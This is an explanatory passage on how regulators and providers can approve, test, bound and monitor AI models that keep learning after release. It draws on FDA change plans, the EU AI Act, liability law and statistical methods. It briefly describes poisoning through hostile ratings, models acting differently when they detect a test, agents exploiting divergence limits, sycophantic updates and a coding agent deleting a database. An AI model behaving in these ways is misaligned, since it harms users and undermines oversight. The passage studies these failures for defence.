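A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is a heavy burden for a company that hopes to retrain its model every few months. In 2019 the FDA suggested letting manufacturers describe planned changes in their original application, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

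The FDA explained in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) that a plan should have three parts. It issued the current version under the same title in August 2025.

The first is a description of the changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Examples include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer states how often it expects to update the device, and whether every hospital will get the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt to its own patients. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

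The next part is a protocol for making and checking each change, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the update procedure. The test data has to be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer should also check that an update does not worsen anything it was not meant to change, and decide beforehand when it would roll an update back. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) adds that if a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out.

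In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks. It compares the device with and without each change, then assesses the combined effect of all the changes. A manufacturer that does this properly should notice if small losses are adding up.

The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once the FDA has authorized it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Seizure is a much stronger sanction than a customer's right to cancel a contract.

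### A patient monitor that learns to raise fewer false alarms

One of the guidance's examples is patient-monitoring software. According to Brown and Szewczyk's summary, the plan covers retraining the model to reduce false alarms but not adding a new predictive claim.

Suppose, for example, that the manufacturer's test data contains 1,000 emergencies. The authorized version catches 950 of them and raises 300 false alarms. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version still catches at least 950 emergencies.

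| Retrained version | Emergencies caught | False alarms | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 951 | 180 | Release it under the plan |
| B | 930 | 120 | Keep the old version, because B misses 20 more emergencies |
| C, which also claims to predict emergencies an hour ahead | 955 | 170 | Apply to the FDA again |

Version C catches the most emergencies but needs a new application, because the FDA has not reviewed how reliable its predictions are or how nurses would act on them. The manufacturer could presumably release the improved alarms under the plan if it left out the predictions.

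Version A is allowed, but some of the 49 emergencies it misses could be negative flips. The manufacturer could guard against this by limiting such flips or setting pass marks for particular groups of patients.

In another of the guidance's examples, the maker of a skin-lesion tool plans to support more smartphones, provided their cameras meet a minimum standard. The maker would need a new application to add thermal imaging or to offer the tool to patients. The model might perform well after either change, but the FDA based its original decision on evidence about a different kind of image or user.

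### Automatic updates, and how many devices have plans

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates without a person approving each one. A plan can provide for continuous updates. However, the FDA considers automatic updates more complex, suggests limiting how far they can go, and recommends that manufacturers discuss them with the agency early. A five-hour update cycle like Cursor's would therefore be possible in principle, if every checkpoint passed the plan's tests.

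Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The share may be growing. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 30 plans among 295 devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, though the two counts may not cover the same set of devices. Neither figure separates automatic updates from manual ones.

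Dabek and colleagues think unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back. One may be that a company has to know what it will want to change before it has much experience of the device in use.

Hospitals may also struggle to find out what a plan allows. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment, and found all four for only 72% of the plans. The FDA presumably saw more when it reviewed the applications, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device may not have access to the same information.

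### What the EU requires of high-risk systems that learn

The AI Act's detailed product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in some regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness, or pricing life and health insurance. A code editor or an assistant that sorts claim letters would probably fall outside the list.

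Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in July. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. This gives customers a published figure to check later versions against, which most contracts lack. But the Act does not specify what level is "appropriate", and an overall accuracy figure could hide many negative flips (cases that an earlier version got right and a later one gets wrong).

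Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly ranks graduates of one university low. Employers then interview and hire few of them, which is used as evidence in the next round of training that they were weak candidates. The provider could weaken this feedback loop by having people assess a random sample of low-ranked applicants and training on those judgments too.

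The article also requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning "where appropriate". It sets no limit on how much an attacker may change the model. Hostile ratings barely affected general-knowledge scores in the experiments, so a provider that checked only overall accuracy would have a weak case that its measures were adequate.

### When does an update need a new assessment?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

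Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. Under Recital 128, which helps courts interpret the article, that assessment should also have covered these changes.

The provider of a credit-scoring system might plan to retrain it every month on repayment records. The documentation sets the types of input, the highest acceptable error rate and the largest acceptable difference in error rates between groups of applicants. An update that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. Adding applicants' social media posts as an input would be an unplanned change, and would require a new assessment if it affected compliance. Offering the system for pricing health insurance would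 also require one, because that is a new purpose.

This exemption should not cover a provider that writes only "the model will improve with use", because the Act calls for a detailed description of the planned changes. But the Act gives much less guidance than the FDA on how to test each change.

The other big difference is who approves the plan. For most of the Act's listed purposes, including credit and recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. It both decides which future changes are acceptable and confirms that they comply. Authorities can check afterwards, and providers must keep the documentation for ten years, but a customer should not treat such a plan as equivalent to one the FDA has reviewed.

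### Start dates and systems already on the market

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

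It is unclear how this exemption works for a product that keeps learning. Recital 177 of the Act treats a "significant" change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider could not have included future changes in one. The first retraining that affects compliance could therefore end the exemption. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to freeze the model, even if an improved one would serve customers better.

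### What happens when a provider updates a general-purpose model?

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fall under a separate part of the Act, which has no procedure for approving changes in advance. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run, and the provider's later training counts as part of the same model. Retraining on customers' ratings therefore does not create a new model in law, even if the model behaves very differently afterwards.

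The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risks", the provider must also evaluate and reduce them. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a provider should also complete a new risk assessment before releasing a change that would materially undermine its earlier case that the risks are acceptable. These duties are aimed at large-scale harm, such as help with making weapons, and would not normally cover a rise in wrongly refused insurance claims.

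A business can take on the high-risk duties by using a general-purpose system for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. If a bank uses a general assistant to judge loan applicants, and the assistant's maker did not intend that use, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. To plan future changes, the bank needs information about the model that only the maker has. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs, and under the July amendments, failing to do so can lead to a fine. The bank would probably find it easier to pin a snapshot of the model.

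### Who pays when a product learns to be dangerous?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, even if customers use it over the internet.

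A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. One of the directive's recitals states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. A provider would therefore have a poor defense if it argued that the model had learned dangerous behavior from its users.

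Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defense if the defect came from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. Suppose a patient monitor is safe when a hospital buys it in 2027, but an automatic update in 2029 makes it miss a dangerous heart rhythm. A patient harmed as a result could claim against the manufacturer.

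Proving the defect might be difficult, because a product updated every few hours could be running a different version by the evening. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, and they presume a defect if it fails to do so. But these rules may be of little use if the manufacturer deleted the old checkpoint long before anyone complained. Manufacturers of products that could injure people should keep each checkpoint and its test results, or at least enough to recreate them.

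Advice from a chatbot is a less certain case. The directive covers software but not information as such, so courts may have to decide whether a harmful answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

Businesses get little from the directive because only individuals can claim. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses. If an update to a coding agent made it delete a company's database, the company would have no claim, but someone who lost family photographs in the same way might have one.

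The insurer with 1,000 extra refusals a month would therefore recover none of its staff costs. The directive could even increase a business's legal risk, since a company that builds a health app on another company's model can be liable as the app's manufacturer. The app company's contract with the model's provider can't limit what it owes an injured user.

### What can consumers do about a service that changes?

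Consumers have better protection against updates that are merely worse. Directive (EU) 2019/770 covers digital services supplied to people acting outside their work, including many free services that collect personal data. If a provider changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to the agreed and expected standard, it has to meet these conditions:

- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
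- The consumer must not have to pay extra.
- The provider must tell the consumer clearly about the change.
- If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must give reasonable notice, for example by email. The consumer can then leave free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

The right to leave does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard. This gives providers a legal reason to offer something like version pinning to ordinary subscribers.

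These rights override any contract terms that would weaken them. The term that lets Anysphere change or remove paid features without telling individual users should therefore not bind an EU consumer who uses Cursor for a hobby. The directive would normally not cover a freelance programmer who uses Cursor for work.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, on 15 days' notice, is a harder case. An EU subscriber who had paid in advance because they preferred GPT-4o could argue that losing it was more than a minor disadvantage. OpenAI could reply that it had replaced the model with better ones. The test is objective, so the subscriber's attachment to GPT-4o would not be enough to prove that the disadvantage was more than minor.

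The rules were designed for changes that a provider can describe and announce, so they fit continued learning poorly. Consumers would not want an email every five hours, and most individual updates would have only a minor effect. But minor losses can add up, and the directive does not specify whether to judge updates separately or together. Judging them together seems fairer, because otherwise a provider could avoid giving notice by splitting a large change into small steps.

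### Could a regulator approve a general-purpose assistant in advance?

The FDA's approach depends on knowing what the product is for. The manufacturer of a patient monitor can collect examples of emergencies, decide how many the monitor must detect, and test it on them again after every update. The provider of a general-purpose assistant can't list everything the assistant will be used for, let alone set a pass mark for each use.

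The FDA is already facing part of this problem. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. According to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can accept open-ended requests, perform many tasks and respond differently to similar inputs. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

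The paper raises the possibility of assessing competencies. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA asks 26 questions on this and other subjects, including monitoring after release and AI agents. To assess a competency, a regulator might test whether an assistant recognizes symptoms that need urgent care, without trying to predict every conversation in which they could come up. Medical licensing works similarly, since no exam covers every patient a doctor will meet. An AI model has an advantage over a doctor because it can retake the exam after every update.

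But passing an exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor. An update can leave the exam score unchanged while damaging a related skill. FDA (2026) therefore discusses clinical confirmation as well as benchmarks. A clinical study could take weeks or months, depending on how the FDA designed it, and a provider could not repeat it for every checkpoint.

The FDA also asks about master files for foundation models, the general models on which companies build specialized products. In existing master files, a supplier gives the FDA confidential information that other companies can rely on in their applications without seeing it. This could help a small company whose medical chatbot depends on a model from OpenAI or Google. It would be most useful if the supplier also had to report changes to the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*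 (2026) notes that the FDA's paper proposes no policy and does not address whether these ideas would fit within the agency's existing legal powers.

For an assistant with no fixed purpose, advance approval seems workable for a short list of behaviors that should stay the same in every use. A regulator could require, for example, that no update make the assistant more willing to help with a biological weapon or more likely to claim to have completed a task when it hasn't. The provider would compare each checkpoint with the originally approved version, as in the insurer's draft clause. Such a plan would not protect the insurer from wrongly refused claims, so the insurer or a specialist supplier would need a separate plan for claims handling, with its own test cases and a model version that stays fixed between approved updates.

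## How can the behavior of a changing model be tested and bounded?

A promise about behavior is testable once it specifies a checkpoint, a population of inputs, a limit on the failure rate and a level of confidence. For example, a provider might promise an insurer, with 95% confidence, that a particular checkpoint invents a policy term in fewer than 0.1% of its answers to letters like those the insurer received last quarter.

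### How many tests does a guarantee need?

If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 5% after 2,995 tests. A clean run of 2,995 is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower. In general, the number of tests needed is

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε)

where ε is the promised limit and α is the accepted risk of passing a model that exceeds it. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automated graders, uses this formula to refuse a certificate when the sample is too small for even a perfect result to earn one.

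Frequent updates increase the number of tests needed. A provider that releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor has done, releases 1,752 a year. If every checkpoint failed slightly more often than promised, about 88 (5% of 1,752) would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident that all the year's promises hold, the provider can most simply divide the 5% risk equally among the checkpoints. Each checkpoint then needs about 10,500 tests without a failure, for a total of about 18 million tests a year.

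A perfect score is also hard for a good model to achieve. The last column below shows how often a model would pass the test if it failed on one answer in 10,000, a tenth of the failure rate the promise allows.

| Promise covers | Failures allowed | Tests per checkpoint | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| One checkpoint | 1 | about 4,700 | 92% |
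| All 1,752 checkpoints | 0 | about 10,500 | 35% |
| All 1,752 checkpoints | 3 | about 17,400 | 90% |

Providers should therefore run more tests and allow a few failures. They have to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 5%. Running 17,400 tests in five hours is practical for short answers that software can grade. For an agent that works for an hour on each task, the provider would have to run about 3,500 agents at once for the whole five hours.

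### Rare failures need other evidence

The number of tests needed to show that a failure is rare grows in proportion to its rarity. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models a million times on variants of school mathematics problems. If a model never failed, this was enough to show that its failure rate was below 0.00053%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

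Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety tests are informative about some harms and nearly useless for others. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts with no failures, so a set of 520 harmful prompts is large enough. But a clean result on all 520 is only weak evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

A skilled attack can provide more evidence than a larger test set. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack works 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide in the 0.1% comparison. Those percentages are hard to establish, but they matter because an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence.

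Providers can also estimate how often rare failures occur by making them more common in tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, this can estimate a harm probability near one in 10,000 for a given prompt. The method works well for providers checking known dangers, but customers of a closed model can't use it, and it may miss harms that the unsafe version doesn't produce.

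### What a clean result leaves out

The guarantee covers only inputs like the ones in the test. Suppose the insurer's assistant invents policy terms in 0.05% of answers about car claims and 2% of answers about floods. If 1% of letters concern floods, the overall rate is 0.07%, within the limit. After a storm, floods make up 20% of letters and the rate rises to 0.44%, although the model hasn't changed.

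A model's settings can also affect its safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In one model, with the same weights, the share of unsafe final answers to harmful requests rose from 31.7% to 40.8% when reasoning was on. A guarantee should therefore state the reasoning setting and system prompt as well as the checkpoint.

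The arithmetic also holds only if the tests are independent. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 letters provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 different letters. Kaur adds that a model might recognize that it is being tested and adopt one cautious strategy throughout, in which case thousands of clean answers would show little more than that single choice.

### Why test sets wear out

A test also loses value each time the provider uses the result to decide what to release. A checkpoint that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If the provider tries 20 such checkpoints and ships any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the results are independent. Engineers who keep choosing changes by their test scores can also gradually tune a model to the test, even if no test question enters the training data.

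The remedy is to test on fresh cases. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) test each proposed update only on data collected after the developer proposed it. A busy product receives enough requests for this, but someone has to determine the correct answers. Customers with strict privacy settings may also keep their requests out of the tests, so the sample can underrepresent the companies most likely to want a guarantee.

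### Which version should an update have to match?

Suppose a provider accepts any update that scores at most m points below a reference version. If s₀ is the original score, the choice of reference determines how low the score can be after k updates:

| Reference | Lowest score the rule permits after k updates |
|---|---|
| The previous version | s₀ − km |
| The original version | s₀ − m |
| Every version approved so far | The best approved score − m |

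Under the rule in the top row, small losses can keep adding up. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep", after a similar problem in drug trials where each new drug has to be only about as good as the last.

Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose proposed updates gradually made its diagnostic software worse. The software began at about 79% on two measures of performance. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching roles each time. Performance fell to about 72% when each update was compared with the previous version, but stayed at 78% when each was compared with the original or with every approved version.

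However, if updates are compared only with the original, later improvements can be lost. In another simulation, the software started at about 70%, and the manufacturer's proposals first improved and then alternated between better and worse. The final version scored 75% when updates were compared only with the original, and 80% when they had to match every approved version. Providers should probably keep the certified version as a permanent minimum and add a new reference whenever they make a substantial improvement.

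The comparison needs enough cases to detect a small loss, and negative flips make this harder. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines how many test items it takes to show that two versions score within two points of each other. The number rises with the share of items on which one version is right and the other wrong. A standard approximation, for two equally good versions and an 80% chance of success, is

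n ≈ 8.6d / m²

where d is that share and m is the margin, here 0.02. If 5% of answers flip, about 1,070 items are enough. If 20% flip, as in the Llama update on sentence completion, it takes about 4,300. The 2,000 requests in the insurer's draft clause would be enough for the smaller update but not the larger one.

These protections work poorly when the population keeps changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for preventing bio-creep assume data from a constant population. Feng and colleagues tested a case where bad updates looked better at particular moments. Even under their stricter rule, the final software scored 63%, while the original would have scored 77% if left alone. They suggest automatic approval between full expert reviews every couple of years. A model that changes every few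 hours would presumably need those reviews more often.

### What limiting the divergence buys

A provider could instead limit how much the model's answers may change, without listing every behavior to protect. The usual measure is the KL divergence introduced earlier, written here as KL(π‖π₀), where π is the new version and π₀ is the old one. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

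Consider any outcome, such as a harmful answer, that has probability p under the old version and q under the new one. Sorting all answers into "harmful" and "not harmful" discards information, so it can't increase the divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this fact to obtain

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side is always at least 2(q − p)². To see why, hold p fixed and subtract 2(q − p)² from it. The difference is zero and flat at q = p, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4. That is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most one quarter, so the difference never drops below zero. Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

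|q − p| ≤ √(KL/2)

With a limit of 0.02 nats, no outcome's probability can change by more than √0.01, or 10 percentage points. This bound applies even to behaviors that nobody thought to test, but it would still allow a harm that occurs in 0.1% of answers to rise to 10.1%.

The longer formula gives a tighter limit of about 1.2%, which is still a twelvefold increase. To keep the rate below 0.2%, the divergence limit would have to be fifty times smaller, about 0.0004 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues, who used the divergence to predict forgetting, calculated it with the two versions in the opposite order. In that order, a limit of 0.02 nats would let the rate reach about 2.4%.

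*Sparse but Critical* (2026) expresses the divergence for a whole response as the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so longer answers reach a fixed limit sooner. A limit of 0.02 nats on a 500-token answer allows an average of 0.00004 nats per token. At the same rate, an agent's 50,000-token session could diverge by 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality would then set no effective limit, because it would allow the probability of a behavior to change by up to 100 percentage points.

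Averages over prompts can also hide large changes. An average divergence of 0.02 nats could mean no change on 99% of prompts and 2 nats on the rest, where the probability of a harm could rise from 0.1% to about 39%. The bound applies only where the provider measured the divergence. Latif and colleagues, who trained with a safety instruction in the prompt and tested without it, warn that a small divergence during training does not bound the change in ordinary chat.

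A divergence limit needs a fixed reference for the same reason a test score does, but a fixed reference can interfere with training. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on making reinforcement learning more stable, resets its reference to the best model so far. It reports that performance deteriorated rapidly when the model was kept close to the original instead. A provider could let the training reference change and still measure each checkpoint's distance from the certified version before release.

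More capable agents might find ways to do harm within the limit. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that the constraint can become unreliable when the trusted model is a predictor trained by imitation. Such a predictor gives some probability to actions it can't rule out. An agent can always choose an action that the predictor gave a one in 1,000 chance, and doing so uses only 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) of the limit, which is small compared with the total for a long task. The researchers say today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly, although an experiment with a language model suggested it could matter in practice.

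### Capping the ratio, or the weights

For rare harms, it is better to limit how many times likelier any answer can become. If no answer is more than β times as likely under the new version, adding up the harmful answers gives

q ≤ βp

If a new version can be at most twice as likely as the old one to give any particular answer (β = 2), a harm that occurred 0.1% of the time can't occur more than 0.2% of the time. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe older version to choose how large a ratio to allow, given the customer's stated limit on the expected rate of violations. Software then rejects some of the new version's proposed answers to stay within that ratio. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but it assumes that conditions around the model stay the same. The paper reports tests on choosing experiments and designing biological molecules,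 but not on a chatbot that learns from customers.

The cap also restricts useful learning. A library released last month may have had almost no chance of appearing in the old model's code, and it would still rarely appear if that chance doubled. The provider would have to allow exceptions and test each one separately.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits the weights themselves. It calculates a range for each weight such that any combination within the ranges keeps accuracy on a chosen task above a set level. If an update falls outside the ranges, the software moves it back inside. The guarantee holds whatever data caused the update, even data from a hostile customer.

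The method gave useful guarantees for image recognition, hate-speech detection and judging the sentiment of reviews. In deeper and wider networks, however, the calculation becomes more conservative, and the early layers may have almost no room to change. The method is a promising way to protect a classifier that learns, but nobody could yet use it to promise that a large language model will keep refusing dangerous requests. It also leaves every behavior outside the chosen task unprotected.

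### Watching the error rate in live use

Live monitoring can catch failures that the test cases didn't cover, but repeated checks cause false alarms. If an insurer tests each day's results at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month when nothing is wrong (1 − 0.95³⁰).

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with bounds that stay valid however often somebody looks. Their method calculates an upper bound on the error rate at approval, U, and a lower bound on the average live rate so far, L. It raises an alarm when

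L > U + tolerance

The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%, however the population drifts during monitoring. It requires correct answers for some requests, but these can arrive late.

The live rate is an average since monitoring began, so a long stable period can delay the alarm. Suppose U is 2.6% and the tolerance is one percentage point, which puts the alarm threshold at 3.6%. If the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims for 60 days and an update then raises this to 7%, the average takes another four weeks to pass the threshold, even with perfect measurement. Restarting the monitor at the update would help, since 500 to 1,000 checked requests would then probably be enough to detect the change. At 100 checks a day, that would take five to ten days, during which a provider that releases a checkpoint every five hours would release 24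 to 48 more.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every time point, so the tester doesn't need to know when the change happened. But *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that detection takes longer on average when the increase in errors is smaller. Monitoring therefore supports a promise to detect a substantial decline, but a small one may continue for a long time before it triggers an alarm.

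Checking answers by hand is the main expense. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human judgments with many from an AI judge. Suppose the AI judge finds errors in 6% of 10,000 answers. On 300 other answers, staff find errors in 7% and the judge in 5%. The judge's rate on those answers is two points too low, so the corrected estimate is 6% plus two points, or 8%. The method's limit on false alarms holds even if the judge is poor, although a poor judge saves little work.

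*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a way to detect harmful shifts without using correct answers during monitoring. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions that are hard to verify. An insurer that can check even a few claims a day should do so. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) aim to help find the cause of a shift as well as detect it, which would be valuable when a change in the model's weights and a change in its customers look alike.

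An outside auditor can compare the live model with the approved one. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send the same prompts to both models and score the answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then places bets on how the two sets of scores will differ, starting with an imaginary $1. If the models behave alike, the bets make no profit on average, so reaching $20 is evidence of a change at the 5% level. The auditor can also set a tolerance for small differences.

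The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the mildest changes to Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. A regulator could run the test through an ordinary API, but only if the provider kept the approved version available. The test would also miss any behavior that the scoring didn't measure.

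### Limiting the damage from a bad update

Some failures will get past every test, so a provider also needs ways to contain them.

| Method | Promise it supports | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | A new version handles only a small share of requests until it passes live checks | Harm that appears after the trial ends |
| Rollback | The provider will restore an approved version within a set time | Damage already done, such as a deleted database |
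| Customer's regression tests | A version that fails them will not handle that customer's requests | Negative flips on other requests |
| Separate adapter per customer | Other customers' data will not change this customer's model | Bad feedback from the customer's own staff |

Staged rollout would have helped the insurer whose wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 7%. If the new version had handled 5% of the insurer's requests for three days, or about 100 requests, it would have caused five extra wrongful refusals. The full release caused 2,000 over two months. Staff who checked all 100 requests would expect to find about seven wrongful refusals instead of two, which should make them suspicious. But the trial has to measure the right thing, and OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o didn't do that.

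Rollback depends on knowing which version to restore. If refusals have gradually weakened over 200 checkpoints, yesterday's model has nearly the same fault as today's. The provider should keep the last version that passed a full review ready to run, along with the serving software it needs. The provider also has to remove the data that caused the fault, or the next round of training may bring it back.

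Customers' own tests catch obvious breakage well, but passing all 200 cases in a test only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. These tests are also awkward to use as a condition for releasing a shared model. If 1,000 customers each supply a test that has a 5% chance of failing an acceptable version, about 50 tests will fail at every release. Serving those 50 customers an older version would be more practical than stopping the release for everyone.

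Giving each customer a separate adapter contains hostile ratings better than any filter, because one customer's feedback never reaches another's weights. But the provider must freeze the shared base model, and customers no longer benefit from what the model would have learned from each other's use. At 2,995 tests per adapter, 500 customers would require about 1.5 million tests for each round of updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a certified range of weights could let customers tune a model while the provider guarantees selected behavior, although their method would first have to work at that scale.

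### Are the Oxford proposals ready to use?

In a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes four ways to deal with evaluations that become outdated as a model changes: limiting drift, logging updates, separating stable components from those that learn, and certifying models continuously. Barez acknowledges that none is fully developed, but some are closer to use than others.

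A drift limit would trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. A provider can already measure drift with test scores or KL divergence, as long as it compares the model with the approved version. A regulator would still have to choose the measure. The calculations above suggest that one overall number would be a poor choice, because a limit loose enough for useful learning would also permit large changes in rare harms. It would be more useful to set separate limits for a few serious behaviors and use divergence as an additional warning.

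Update logs are the easiest proposal to adopt. A provider that recorded the data, reward settings, test results and release time for each checkpoint could promise to investigate incidents. It could also identify which customers received a faulty version. But a log does not prevent incidents by itself, and even a complete one may not reveal which of several million reactions caused a change. Keeping raw customer data also creates a privacy risk, so a provider may have to keep only identifiers and summaries after a fixed period.

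Separating components is harder. Providers can already run a frozen safety filter outside the model and promise that the filter's weights won't change. Its performance could still decline if the learning model started to phrase harmful answers in ways that were absent from the filter's training data. The problem is worse inside the model, because freezing the weights that matter most for refusals doesn't freeze the signals they receive from the layers that keep learning.

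Barez hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually help. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features responsible for refusals, a provider could check them after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. This might reveal damage before the model's answers changed. But current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and researchers lack mature tools for tracking such features through training. Until then, continuous certification will have to rely mainly on testing behavior. An auditor could start with a test like the one by Richter and colleagues, comparing the current model with an approved version that the provider agrees to keep available.
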